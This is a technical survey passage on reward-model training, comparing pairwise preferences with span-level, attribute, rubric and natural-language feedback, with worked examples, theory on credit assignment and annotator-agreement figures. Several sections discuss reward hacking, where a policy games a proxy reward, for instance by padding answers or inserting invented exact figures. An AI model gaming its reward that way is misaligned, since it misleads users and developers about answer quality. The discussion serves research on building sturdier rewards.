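# Fine-grained, span-level and natural-language feedback as alternatives to pairwise preferences in reward modeling

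## What a pairwise preference records and what richer feedback adds

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. Developers use these numbers to train chat models on tasks where no formula can check the work, such as explaining something clearly or giving sound advice. They train most reward models on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The resulting label, called a pairwise preference, is a kind of holistic feedback, meaning one judgment of a whole answer with no record of what was good or bad in it, or where.

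Besides choosing between two responses, annotators can mark the false sentence, score correctness and clarity separately, rewrite the answer, comment on it in ordinary language, or go through a checklist. Researchers have built reward signals from all of these. They still disagree about whether such signals are more accurate than those built from comparisons, and whether they are harder to exploit.

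### Training on comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual template, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate answers written by hired labelers. It then collected comparisons between answers, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the language model to score well on the reward model. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

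Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

To make the reward model, OpenAI took a language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. The Bradley–Terry model connects that number to the labels. It began, as Sun (2024) notes in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, as a tool for matching players in games. In the form given by the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item i has a hidden strength p_i, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, only the difference between the scores matters:

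P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.5 higher than the other. The formula gives that choice a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. With equal scores, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the annotator had picked the lower-scored answer, the loss would be 0.97, and training would push the two scores harder in the opposite direction.

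Adding ten points to every score does not change the results of these formulas, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Sun goes further and argues that a reward model does not need exact probabilities either, because it only has to put answers in the right order. The formulas also rest on assumptions that people often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, do not depend on the annotator, and are determined by a single number. The last assumption matters most here because it forces accuracy, relevance and everything else onto one scale.

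In the last step the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization, in OpenAI's case) shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the notation that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the policy π maximizes

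average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref, and it is zero when the two models agree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model trained. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a λ of only 0.001 and allows that the term might be unnecessary.

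Each answer receives a single reward. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by assigning zero to every token (a word or piece of a word) except the last, which receives the whole score. The training algorithm then has to determine which parts of the answer earned or lost the reward, a problem known as credit assignment.

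### One pair of answers in six formats

Take the question "Why does the Moon have phases?" and two answers to it.

**Answer A.** The Sun lights one half of the Moon at all times. As the Moon goes round the Earth, we see a changing share of that lit half. The whole cycle takes about two weeks.

Half of the Moon is always in sunlight, and how much of that half faces us changes as the Moon orbits the Earth. The cycle takes about 29.5 days. Twelve people have walked on the Moon.

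Both responses explain the phases correctly. A ends with a false sentence about the length of the cycle, and B ends with a true but irrelevant sentence. An annotator might record the following.

| Format | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | not preferred | preferred |
| Span labels with categories | "The whole cycle takes about two weeks": false | "Twelve people have walked on the Moon": irrelevant |
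| Attribute scores, 0 to 4 | correctness 2, coherence 4, verbosity 1 | correctness 4, coherence 3, verbosity 2 |
| Written correction | last sentence becomes "The whole cycle takes about 29.5 days" | last sentence deleted |
| Critique | "Partially helpful. The explanation is right, but two weeks is the time from new moon to full moon. The whole cycle takes twice that." | "Mostly helpful. Everything is correct, but the last sentence does not belong in an answer about phases." |
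| Rubric | explains the lit half: met; gives the right cycle length: not met; stays on topic: met | explains the lit half: met; gives the right cycle length: met; stays on topic: not met |

The label records that this annotator preferred B to A on balance, but it does not link that preference to the wrong number or the stray remark. An annotator who preferred longer answers, or who liked the sentence about astronauts, would have given the same label. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general objection that a comparison collapses all criteria into one and so does not reveal which aspects of an answer are right or wrong. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting. In the example, training raises the score of B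 as a whole, so the reward model can learn to favor any feature of B, including the astronaut sentence.

Span labels attach a judgment to a specific stretch of text. Wu and colleagues had crowd workers mark the tokens where each error begins and ends and assign the error a category. The three categories were irrelevance, repetition or incoherence; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information, which applied to the whole answer. They trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence and the factuality model scores each sentence, giving −1 if they detect an error and +1 otherwise. The policy receives a weighted sum of the three models' rewards.

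With the default weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, the last sentence of A receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if both models judge it correctly, and the policy gets this reward at the point of the mistake. The last sentence of B loses 0.3 for irrelevance but gains 0.5 if the factuality model passes it, for a net reward of +0.2. Leaving aside the separate reward for completeness, the policy would then be rewarded for adding the astronauts, even though the annotator had marked them as a fault. The factuality model's output on such sentences is also unpredictable, because annotators did not have to fact-check irrelevant text and the model got no training signal from sentences labeled only as irrelevant.

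Attribute scores rate the whole answer on several named qualities. *HelpSteer* (2023), an NVIDIA dataset, used five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Such scores identify what kind of fault an answer has, but not where it is. The qualities may also overlap. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), correctness correlated with overall helpfulness at 0.94, compared with 0.50 for coherence and 0.06 for verbosity, so the correctness score added little information beyond the helpfulness score.

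Annotation forms often combine several kinds of feedback. The form in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has ratings and checkboxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Contains irrelevant information", and asks for an explanation of 50 to 250 words. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also flagged hallucinations and harmful advice, but the reward-model loss used only their comparisons between responses.

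A written correction is a revised version of the answer. It contains both the location of the fault and the remedy, but a reader has to compare the two versions to find them. The original and corrected answers form a pair that can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. Ideally, they differ only in the fault, so comparing A with its corrected version isolates the fault much better than comparing A with B. This depends on editors making only the requested changes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who collected critiques and corrections for *HelpSteer3*, report that editors in the early rounds commonly made the changes they themselves thought necessary and disregarded the feedback they were supposed to apply.

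Wang and colleagues asked for critiques of two to ten sentences, each opening with a set phrase that rates the answer from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. Three to five people critiqued each answer, and the project kept the three critiques that agreed most. In the Moon example, the critique of A is the only row that explains that two weeks is the time from new moon to full moon, so A has given half the cycle for the whole. Critiques can also come from a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes a critique before it gives a score or a preference.

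A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model draw up 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, and tagged each as Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9), where a pitfall is a common error that the answer should avoid. A judge, again a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is then

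r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

If explaining the lit half is Essential, the right cycle length is Important, and straying off topic is a Pitfall, A scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.6 = 0.73 and B scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.6 = 0.65, so the rubric reverses the annotator's preference. If staying on topic is tagged Optional instead, B wins, 0.85 to 0.65. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that gives undesirable properties negative weights and credits the answer for each one it avoids. In this example, it produces the same scores. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to weigh the criteria.

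These calculations show a drawback of the richer formats. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator decides how much a false statement matters relative to an irrelevant one. With span labels, attribute scores or a rubric, whoever sets the weights makes that decision, and may make it badly. The richer formats therefore provide more information about each fault but less about how much it matters to people, unless annotators also give an overall verdict.

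### Location, category and explanation

The term "fine-grained" covers several different kinds of information about a fault in an answer. One is its location, which allows a denser reward, meaning that the policy is rewarded more often within one answer, such as after each sentence or token instead of once at the end. Another is its category. Wu and colleagues define their method by density and category, but their span labels do not record why the passage is at fault.

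Each can occur without the others. In one of their experiments, on toxic language, Wu and colleagues had a single category and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered or raised a toxicity score, so only the density changed. Attribute scores supply category alone. A critique may supply location, category and explanation at once, but in prose, from which some model has to extract them. Wang and colleagues make their case for written feedback on this ground: a low mark for factual correctness may not be specific enough to show where the mistake lies, especially in an answer of several thousand words. (Usage varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "critique" for an evaluation of a single behavior and lists natural-language feedback as a separate class.)

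The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. If sentence-level labels in three categories beat a holistic preference, the gain may come from location, category, or both, and separating these effects requires an experiment that varies them independently. Information in the labels may also fail to reach the policy. Even a detailed rubric produces a single reward for the whole answer. That reward may be better than an ordinary reward model's score, but it doesn't help the policy any more with credit assignment.

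### Accuracy and resistance to gaming

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs held out from training in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of pairs for which the reward model's score difference has the same sign as the difference in ground-truth reward, the unknown quantity assumed to lie behind the human rankings. Guessing yields 50 percent. Some benchmarks are harder. In Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025), the reward model usually has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25 percent, and for several subjects correctness checks determine the right answer instead of human preferences. Any method that gives each answer a score can be tested this way, whatever labels went into it, but a method based on spans or rubrics needs its weights fixed first.

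A reward resists gaming if true quality keeps rising as training pushes the policy toward higher reward. In reward hacking, this fails: the policy raises the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house where three rooms matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, though the second does twice as much good. A rubric that omits important criteria has the same defect.

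Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. No realistic feedback format will meet that standard, so resistance to hacking has to be a matter of degree, measured by how far one can optimize before true quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large fixed reward model in place of human labelers and training smaller proxies on its labels. As they optimized against the proxies, the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model served as a reference reward, a more trusted score used only for checking. Such a test would not detect flaws that the large model itself misses.

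The benefit of collecting more comparisons grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the starting model. By that formula, when the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only about 40 percent. This is a fair reason to ask whether each label could carry more information, although the result covers only comparisons.

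A reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs and still be easy to exploit, because a policy trained against it produces different answers from those in the pairs. Suppose that in the held-out pairs the answers with exact figures are usually truer, as "29.5 days" is truer than "two weeks". A reward model that did little more than count exact figures would be fairly accurate. But a policy trained against it would put exact figures everywhere, including invented ones, and exact figures would no longer indicate a truer answer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy. The definition doesn't require the correlation to hold for the behavior that optimization produces. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, whereas optimization favors the answers with the highest scores. A rare kind of bad answer with a very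 high score therefore barely lowers accuracy, but it can become common in the trained policy's output.

Experiments partly support this. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. Accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.75 when the reward model only picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and at 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench benchmark scores and training results among top reward models. Accuracy is therefore informative, but it cannot replace a training run.

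A disappointing training run also does not prove that the policy gamed the reward. Razin and colleagues show that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. A policy may therefore improve faster under span-level or rubric rewards because the scores are further apart, even if they are no more accurate.

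## What theory says a finer label can teach

The argument for finer labels is that they contain more information than a comparison and provide it in a form that makes learning easier for the training algorithm. Simple calculations show when each of these claims holds. There are also more general theoretical results, some of which appear to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the data and the reward.

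### Bits in a label

A label with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, and it reaches that maximum only when all the values are equally likely. A comparison without ties has two values, so it carries at most 1 bit. Labeling each sentence of a four-sentence answer right or wrong allows 16 patterns, so the labels together carry up to 4 bits.

These figures are upper bounds. If 95 percent of a policy's sentences are right and errors occur independently, each sentence label carries only 0.29 bits, and four labels carry about 1.1. Annotator mistakes also reduce the information. If right and wrong sentences are equally common but the annotator misjudges one in five, each label provides 0.28 bits about the truth, so four labels again provide about 1.1. An annotator who flipped a coin for every sentence would produce 4 bits of labels with no information about the answer.

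Comparisons also provide less than their maximum of one bit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose an answer whose score is 0.5 higher only 62 percent of the time. If both answers were equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a single choice provides about 0.04 bits of information about which is better.

A label can carry many bits and still be of little use, because it may describe something that hardly matters or that another label already covers. Adding a second five-point scale raises the maximum information by 2.3 bits, but the correctness ratings in *HelpSteer2* nearly duplicated the helpfulness ratings.

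### Graded preferences

A slightly finer label than a plain comparison records how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) analyzes these grades of preference by turning each into a number, for example 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 on a five-level scale. It assumes that the labels are unbiased, meaning that for each pair of answers the average label equals the probability that people prefer the first.

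Under that assumption, and with the usual loss, any candidate reward model has the same expected loss whichever scale is used. With unlimited data, training on two-level or five-level labels would therefore lead to the same reward model. Finer grades help because they vary less at random. If 80 percent of people prefer the first answer, two-level labels vary between 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.16, while an ideal five-level label is 0.8 every time. The paper proves that finer grades never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee of performance on new data.

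In the accompanying experiments, the researchers simulated annotators by drawing labels from the preference probabilities of a reward model with 27 billion parameters. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels. On the RewardBench benchmark, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 76.7 percent with two label levels to 80.2 with three and 81.0 with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gain from two levels to five was only 0.4 points.

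The researchers generated labels that satisfied the assumption, so the experiment does not show whether human labels would. Cautious annotators might choose "slightly better" even when almost everyone would prefer the same response. That would bias the average label, and collecting more labels would not correct the bias.

### Credit assignment in a four-sentence answer

Suppose a policy writes an answer with three true sentences and one false one, and each true sentence scores +1 and each false one −1. The answer's total reward is +2. If the policy's answers average 0, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm given only this total makes all four sentences more likely, including the false one. Given a reward for each sentence, it can make the true sentences more likely and the false one less likely.

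A single reward still works over many answers, because the false sentence lowers the total whenever it appears, but it takes more data. If true and false sentences are equally common and independent, answers with a true third sentence earn 2 points more on average than answers with a false one. The other three sentences add noise with a variance of 3. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 48 answers, or about 304 if each answer has twenty sentences. With a separate reward for the third sentence, one true and one false example are enough.

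The contrast is usually smaller in practice. Standard algorithms credit a sentence with later rewards as well as its own, since an early sentence can lead to a later mistake. Noise in the rewards for all the other sentences therefore still affects the credit given to the first. Algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a prediction of the reward still to come, which also helps when there is only a single final reward.

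### What the payments add up to

Denser rewards can also change which answers are best, depending on how one constructs them. One method is to pay each sentence the change it makes to a score for the whole text. If Φ(k) is the score of the first k sentences, sentence k earns Φ(k) − Φ(k − 1). Over an answer of n sentences, the intermediate scores cancel:

[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(n) − Φ(n − 1)] = Φ(n) − Φ(0)

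Such a sum telescopes. Suppose Answer A about the Moon starts at 0 and scores 3 after its first sentence, 6 after its second and 4 after its third, which is false. The rewards are +3, +3 and −2, which add up to the final score of 4. A harmless remark that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward. Since the starting score, Φ(0), depends only on the prompt, all answers to the same prompt keep the same order, and the best policy is the same as with one final reward. This also holds with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but not if the algorithm discounts later rewards, unless the differences include the discount.

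*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves the general theorem that adding the change in any "potential" function of the state to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Without more knowledge of the task, any other change except rescaling the reward may lead to a worse policy. The paper traces some well-known failures to added rewards that lack this form. In an early example, a program learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress toward a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

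Telescoping can make learning faster, but it cannot make a reward more accurate or harder to game. If the whole-text score overrates long answers, the partial rewards add up to the same inflated score.

Suppose each faultless segment earns +1 and each faulty segment −1. Three true sentences earn 3 points, and adding three true but unnecessary ones raises the total to 6. Five true sentences and one false one earn 4, more than three true sentences alone. The policy can therefore raise its reward by padding, and can make up for a mistake by adding something safe. With Wu and colleagues' default weights, a relevant, true sentence earns 0.8 and a relevant but false one loses 0.2, so one extra true sentence offsets four false ones if we ignore their completeness reward and drift penalty.

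Simple ways to avoid rewarding length have drawbacks. If faultless segments score 0 and faulty ones −1, an empty answer scores as high as a perfect one. Averaging over segments removes the direct reward for length, but padding still dilutes mistakes. If true sentences score 1 and false ones −1, three true sentences and one false one average 0.5, and adding four more true sentences raises the average to 0.75. Any per-segment reward also depends on where segments end, so splitting a true sentence in two can double its reward.

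Rewards per segment also telescope formally, because their running total is itself a score for the text so far, equal to the number of faultless segments minus the number of faulty ones. A designer can test any dense reward by adding it up over a complete answer and asking whether the total would be a sensible grade. Wu and colleagues used both constructions. They rewarded changes in a whole-text score for toxicity and gave fixed rewards per segment for relevance and factual accuracy.

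The same issue arises when developers derive step rewards automatically, by having a model finish an answer several times from a given step and recording how good the results are. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that it is safe to reward each step by its advantage, which is how much it raises the expected final reward, but not by the expected final reward itself. Suppose one route has estimated final rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 after its three steps, and another has 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Adding up these estimates gives 2.4 for the first route and 1.9 for the second, although the second ends higher. If both routes start from an estimate of 0.5, the changes add up to 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which correctly favors the second. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which rewarding steps by the expected final reward makes the policy lose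 at least a third of the maximum reward.

### Whether step labels need fewer examples

In research on mathematical reasoning, outcome supervision means one label for a complete solution, and process supervision means a label for each step. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues is that learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. The theorem applies to offline learning, in which the data are fixed in advance. The learner sees every step of each solution and the sum of the step rewards, but not the individual rewards. It fits a reward model whose step scores add up to the recorded totals, then uses those scores as if someone had labeled the steps.

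This resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, which is possible if the items appear in enough different combinations. For N solutions of H steps, the error in estimating how well a new policy will do is at most of the order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log|R| / N)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be the true reward. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the pair appears in the data. If C does not change, doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many solutions to keep this bound constant. This growth is polynomial, but an increase that large would matter to someone paying for labels.

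The theorem extends to pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards. When two answers have very different rewards, almost everyone chooses the same one, so the choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

Two of the result's assumptions conflict when applied to text. Suppose the writers of the data chose at random between two phrasings at each of ten steps. If the state records only the step number, each choice appears in half of the data and C is at most 2. The reward must then be a sum of step values that ignore earlier text. But a sentence that repeats or contradicts an earlier one is worth less than it would be alone, and missing information does not belong to any one sentence.

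One can solve this by letting the state contain everything written so far, as language models do. Any reward for the whole text can then be written as a sum over steps. But each ten-step answer now has its own final state, which appears in only one in 1,024 of the random answers, so C rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole answers, which can require exponentially more data as answers grow longer. The guarantee they cite for learning from step labels depends on the same coefficient, so one can infer little from the equivalence about how many labels a developer would save. A reward model that recognizes false statements in unfamiliar text can do much better than these bounds, with either kind of label.

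When a policy explores for itself, a reward per step can make a problem much easier to solve. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a problem that is hard to solve in this online setting with a reward only at the end, but that existing algorithms solve in about d²/ε² rounds with a reward per step, where d is the dimension of the problem and ε is the permitted error. Fitting a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons is closer to the offline setting, so the online result matters more when developers keep collecting labels on new answers from a policy as it learns.

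Other results differ in what the learner sees. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as Jia and colleagues do: the learner sees the steps but not verdicts on them. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares learners that see the intermediate steps with learners that see only the final output. For deterministic processes, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the learner sees only the output, but does not grow with it if the learner sees the steps. For random processes, such as a language model sampling its words, there is no universal ratio between the numbers of examples the two learners need, and in some cases the advantage of seeing the steps is arbitrarily large. This is evidence for showing a model worked solutions, rather than for paying annotators to mark each step.

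Outcome labels can also teach a model about steps that nobody has marked. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes a thought about a chain of reasoning before predicting whether the outcome is correct. If correct predictions require tracking which steps are valid, training on outcomes alone favors thoughts that include this information. This fails when the model can predict the outcome from a shortcut in the input or the outcome depends only weakly on the steps. Both problems are likely in ordinary preference data, where length can predict the choice and an annotator may forgive a false sentence in an otherwise helpful answer. A label on the false sentence would help most in those cases.

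These theorems are about the number of solutions that need labels, not the work of labeling each one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant whose reasoning has 12 steps. Process supervision needs a verdict on each step, while outcome supervision needs only one, on the result. If every verdict cost the same, step labels would have to cut the number of solutions by more than a factor of 12 to save money.

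### Feedback in words

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favorable result for rich feedback. In their model, a learner repeatedly attempts a task and receives comments but never sees the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that the comments contradict. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which hypotheses that fit all earlier comments can still disagree substantially about the reward for the next attempt.

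Their main example is a hidden solution with L steps and S options for each step. The last column gives figures for L = 5 and S = 10, without constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

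A learner that is told only whether its whole answer is right may have to try every combination of options across the steps. If a span label marks the first mistake, the learner can solve one step at a time. A written correction also supplies the right option for that step, so the learner doesn't have to search for it.

However, the exponential gap depends on the all-or-nothing reward. If the learner were told how many steps were correct, it could change one step at a time and see whether the count rose, which would take at most 46 attempts in the example. Comparisons would work about as well if the annotator always preferred the solution with more correct steps. The learner could then find the right option at each step with nine comparisons, or 45 in all. Feedback on real answers falls between these extremes. People can usually tell a mostly correct answer from a poor one, so a holistic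 judgment of an explanation is finer than a pass-or-fail mark on a proof.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their dimension, comments are never harder to learn from than rewards if the comments distinguish hypotheses at least as well. The average loss per attempt of their HELiX algorithm approaches zero as attempts accumulate. This result requires that the learner can work out what reward each hypothesis implies and check comments against the hypothesis. It also requires unbiased feedback, which may be noisy but which no wrong hypothesis fits better on average than the true one. A critic who sincerely but consistently says the Moon's cycle lasts two weeks violates this assumption, and more comments from that critic will mislead the learner further.

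One defense is to test what a comment implies before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) introduces TRACE, a method that treats each requirement extracted from a comment as a proposal to be tested. In a movie-recommendation task, one version of TRACE succeeded within 20 attempts in 73 percent of cases, compared with at most 42 percent for the prompting methods tested. When the extracted requirements were deliberately corrupted, it was more robust than a method that accepted them directly, as long as it could still reliably detect false ones, which open-ended advice rarely allows.

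The exponential result concerns a learner revising its attempts at one problem, while a reward model has to judge answers to new prompts. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) presents a separate theory for training a model's weights on comments. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an open question when verbal feedback improves data efficiency or the resulting policy.

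### Different formats as evidence about one reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to compare formats without ranking them in advance. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to choose what has a higher reward:

P(choice c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over all available options c′, r(c) is the reward of the behavior that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. With two answers as the options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Improving an answer counts as choosing the new version over the old. Jeon and colleagues also propose a credit-assignment format in which a person picks the best segment of a given length. If the person instead picks the worst of four sentences, three worth +1 and one worth −1, the formula gives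 a 71 percent chance of picking the bad one at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 3.

Because every format is evidence about the same reward, a learner can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) provides a framework for analysing the ambiguities that different sources leave and how combining sources removes some of them. In the Moon example, the span labels identify a false sentence in A and an irrelevant one in B, and the preference for B suggests that the false sentence matters more.

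Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the true reward, and two labels from the same annotator often aren't. An annotator who believes that the Moon's cycle takes two weeks will leave that claim in A unmarked and may also prefer A. A learner that treats the two labels as separate evidence will then be too confident in a single error.

The most useful format can also change as learning proceeds. Jeon and colleagues calculate which type of feedback should most reduce uncertainty about the reward, and note that the calculation can also account for how much of a person's time each type takes. In their simulated tasks, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later, for refining the reward. The tasks were small, but the results give reason to doubt that one format is best throughout training.

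The approach also requires a correct account of what the person was choosing between. An annotator may leave a sentence unmarked because they checked it and found it true, or because they never checked it. Wu and colleagues' annotators, for example, did not have to fact-check irrelevant sentences. If the learner treats both kinds of unmarked sentence as approved, it will give false statements credit for being true. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

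## How reliably and how quickly people give each kind of feedback

Span labels are of little use if two people mark different faults in the same answer, or if annotators overlook faults they would object to on a second reading. Researchers can measure both problems before they train a model by giving the same text to several annotators, or to one annotator twice. They have rarely done so for chatbot answers. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, because evaluators there have used span labels for longer and on a larger scale.

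### Agreement about answers

Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 300 answers. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed for 83 percent of sub-sentences on whether the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, for 92 percent of sentences on whether the text contained a factual error, and for 85 percent of answers on whether information was missing. The researchers' reward models therefore score whole sub-sentences, sentences or answers.

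The conditions favored agreement. The researchers reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test, chose 15 workers, and monitored their work throughout. The workers also had passages to check each fact against and a human-written answer that showed them how to interpret the question.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) set harder tasks that required reasoning or judgment about a long document, such as designing a staff training program inspired by a restaurant review. Four annotators read pairs of answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. On 100 items that all four annotated, they agreed moderately about which answer was better (Fleiss kappa 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans and on reasons was negligible.

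### Correcting for chance

Wu and colleagues' percentages and this kappa are on different scales. Two annotators sometimes agree by luck, and they do so more often when one label is much more common than the other. If each marks a random 5 percent of sentences as false, they will agree on 90.5 percent of sentences, nearly all of them unmarked. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

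It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's version handles more than two annotators.

Wu and colleagues' label counts allow a rough conversion. Their workers found irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in 7,379 of 15,438 sub-sentences, or about half, and found information missing from 75 percent of answers. The share of sentences with factual errors is less certain. It was 1,600 of 5,011 in the training data, but that total leaves out sentences that workers marked only as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so the table gives a range for shares between 10 and 32 percent. The last row converts the kappa back into a percentage, assuming that each answer in a pair is equally likely to win.

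| Judgment | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Sentence has a factual error | 92% | 57–82% | 0.56–0.82 |
| Answer lacks information | 85% | 62.5% | 0.60 |
| Which of two answers is better (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 73.5% | 50% | 0.47 |

By this estimate, people agree somewhat more on whether a sentence has a particular fault than on which of two answers is better. The difference is modest, and some of it may arise because the questions were easier and the workers were carefully selected. Wu and colleagues state that their workers agreed more on each kind of error than on comparisons, but give no agreement figure for the comparisons.

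Ordinary kappa requires a fixed list of items to label, but annotators who highlight freely decide where each item begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports Krippendorff's unitized alpha, which is designed for such labels, alongside counts of matching spans. Negligible agreement on exact spans is much less informative, because two people can object to the same claim but highlight slightly different words.

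### Error marking in machine translation

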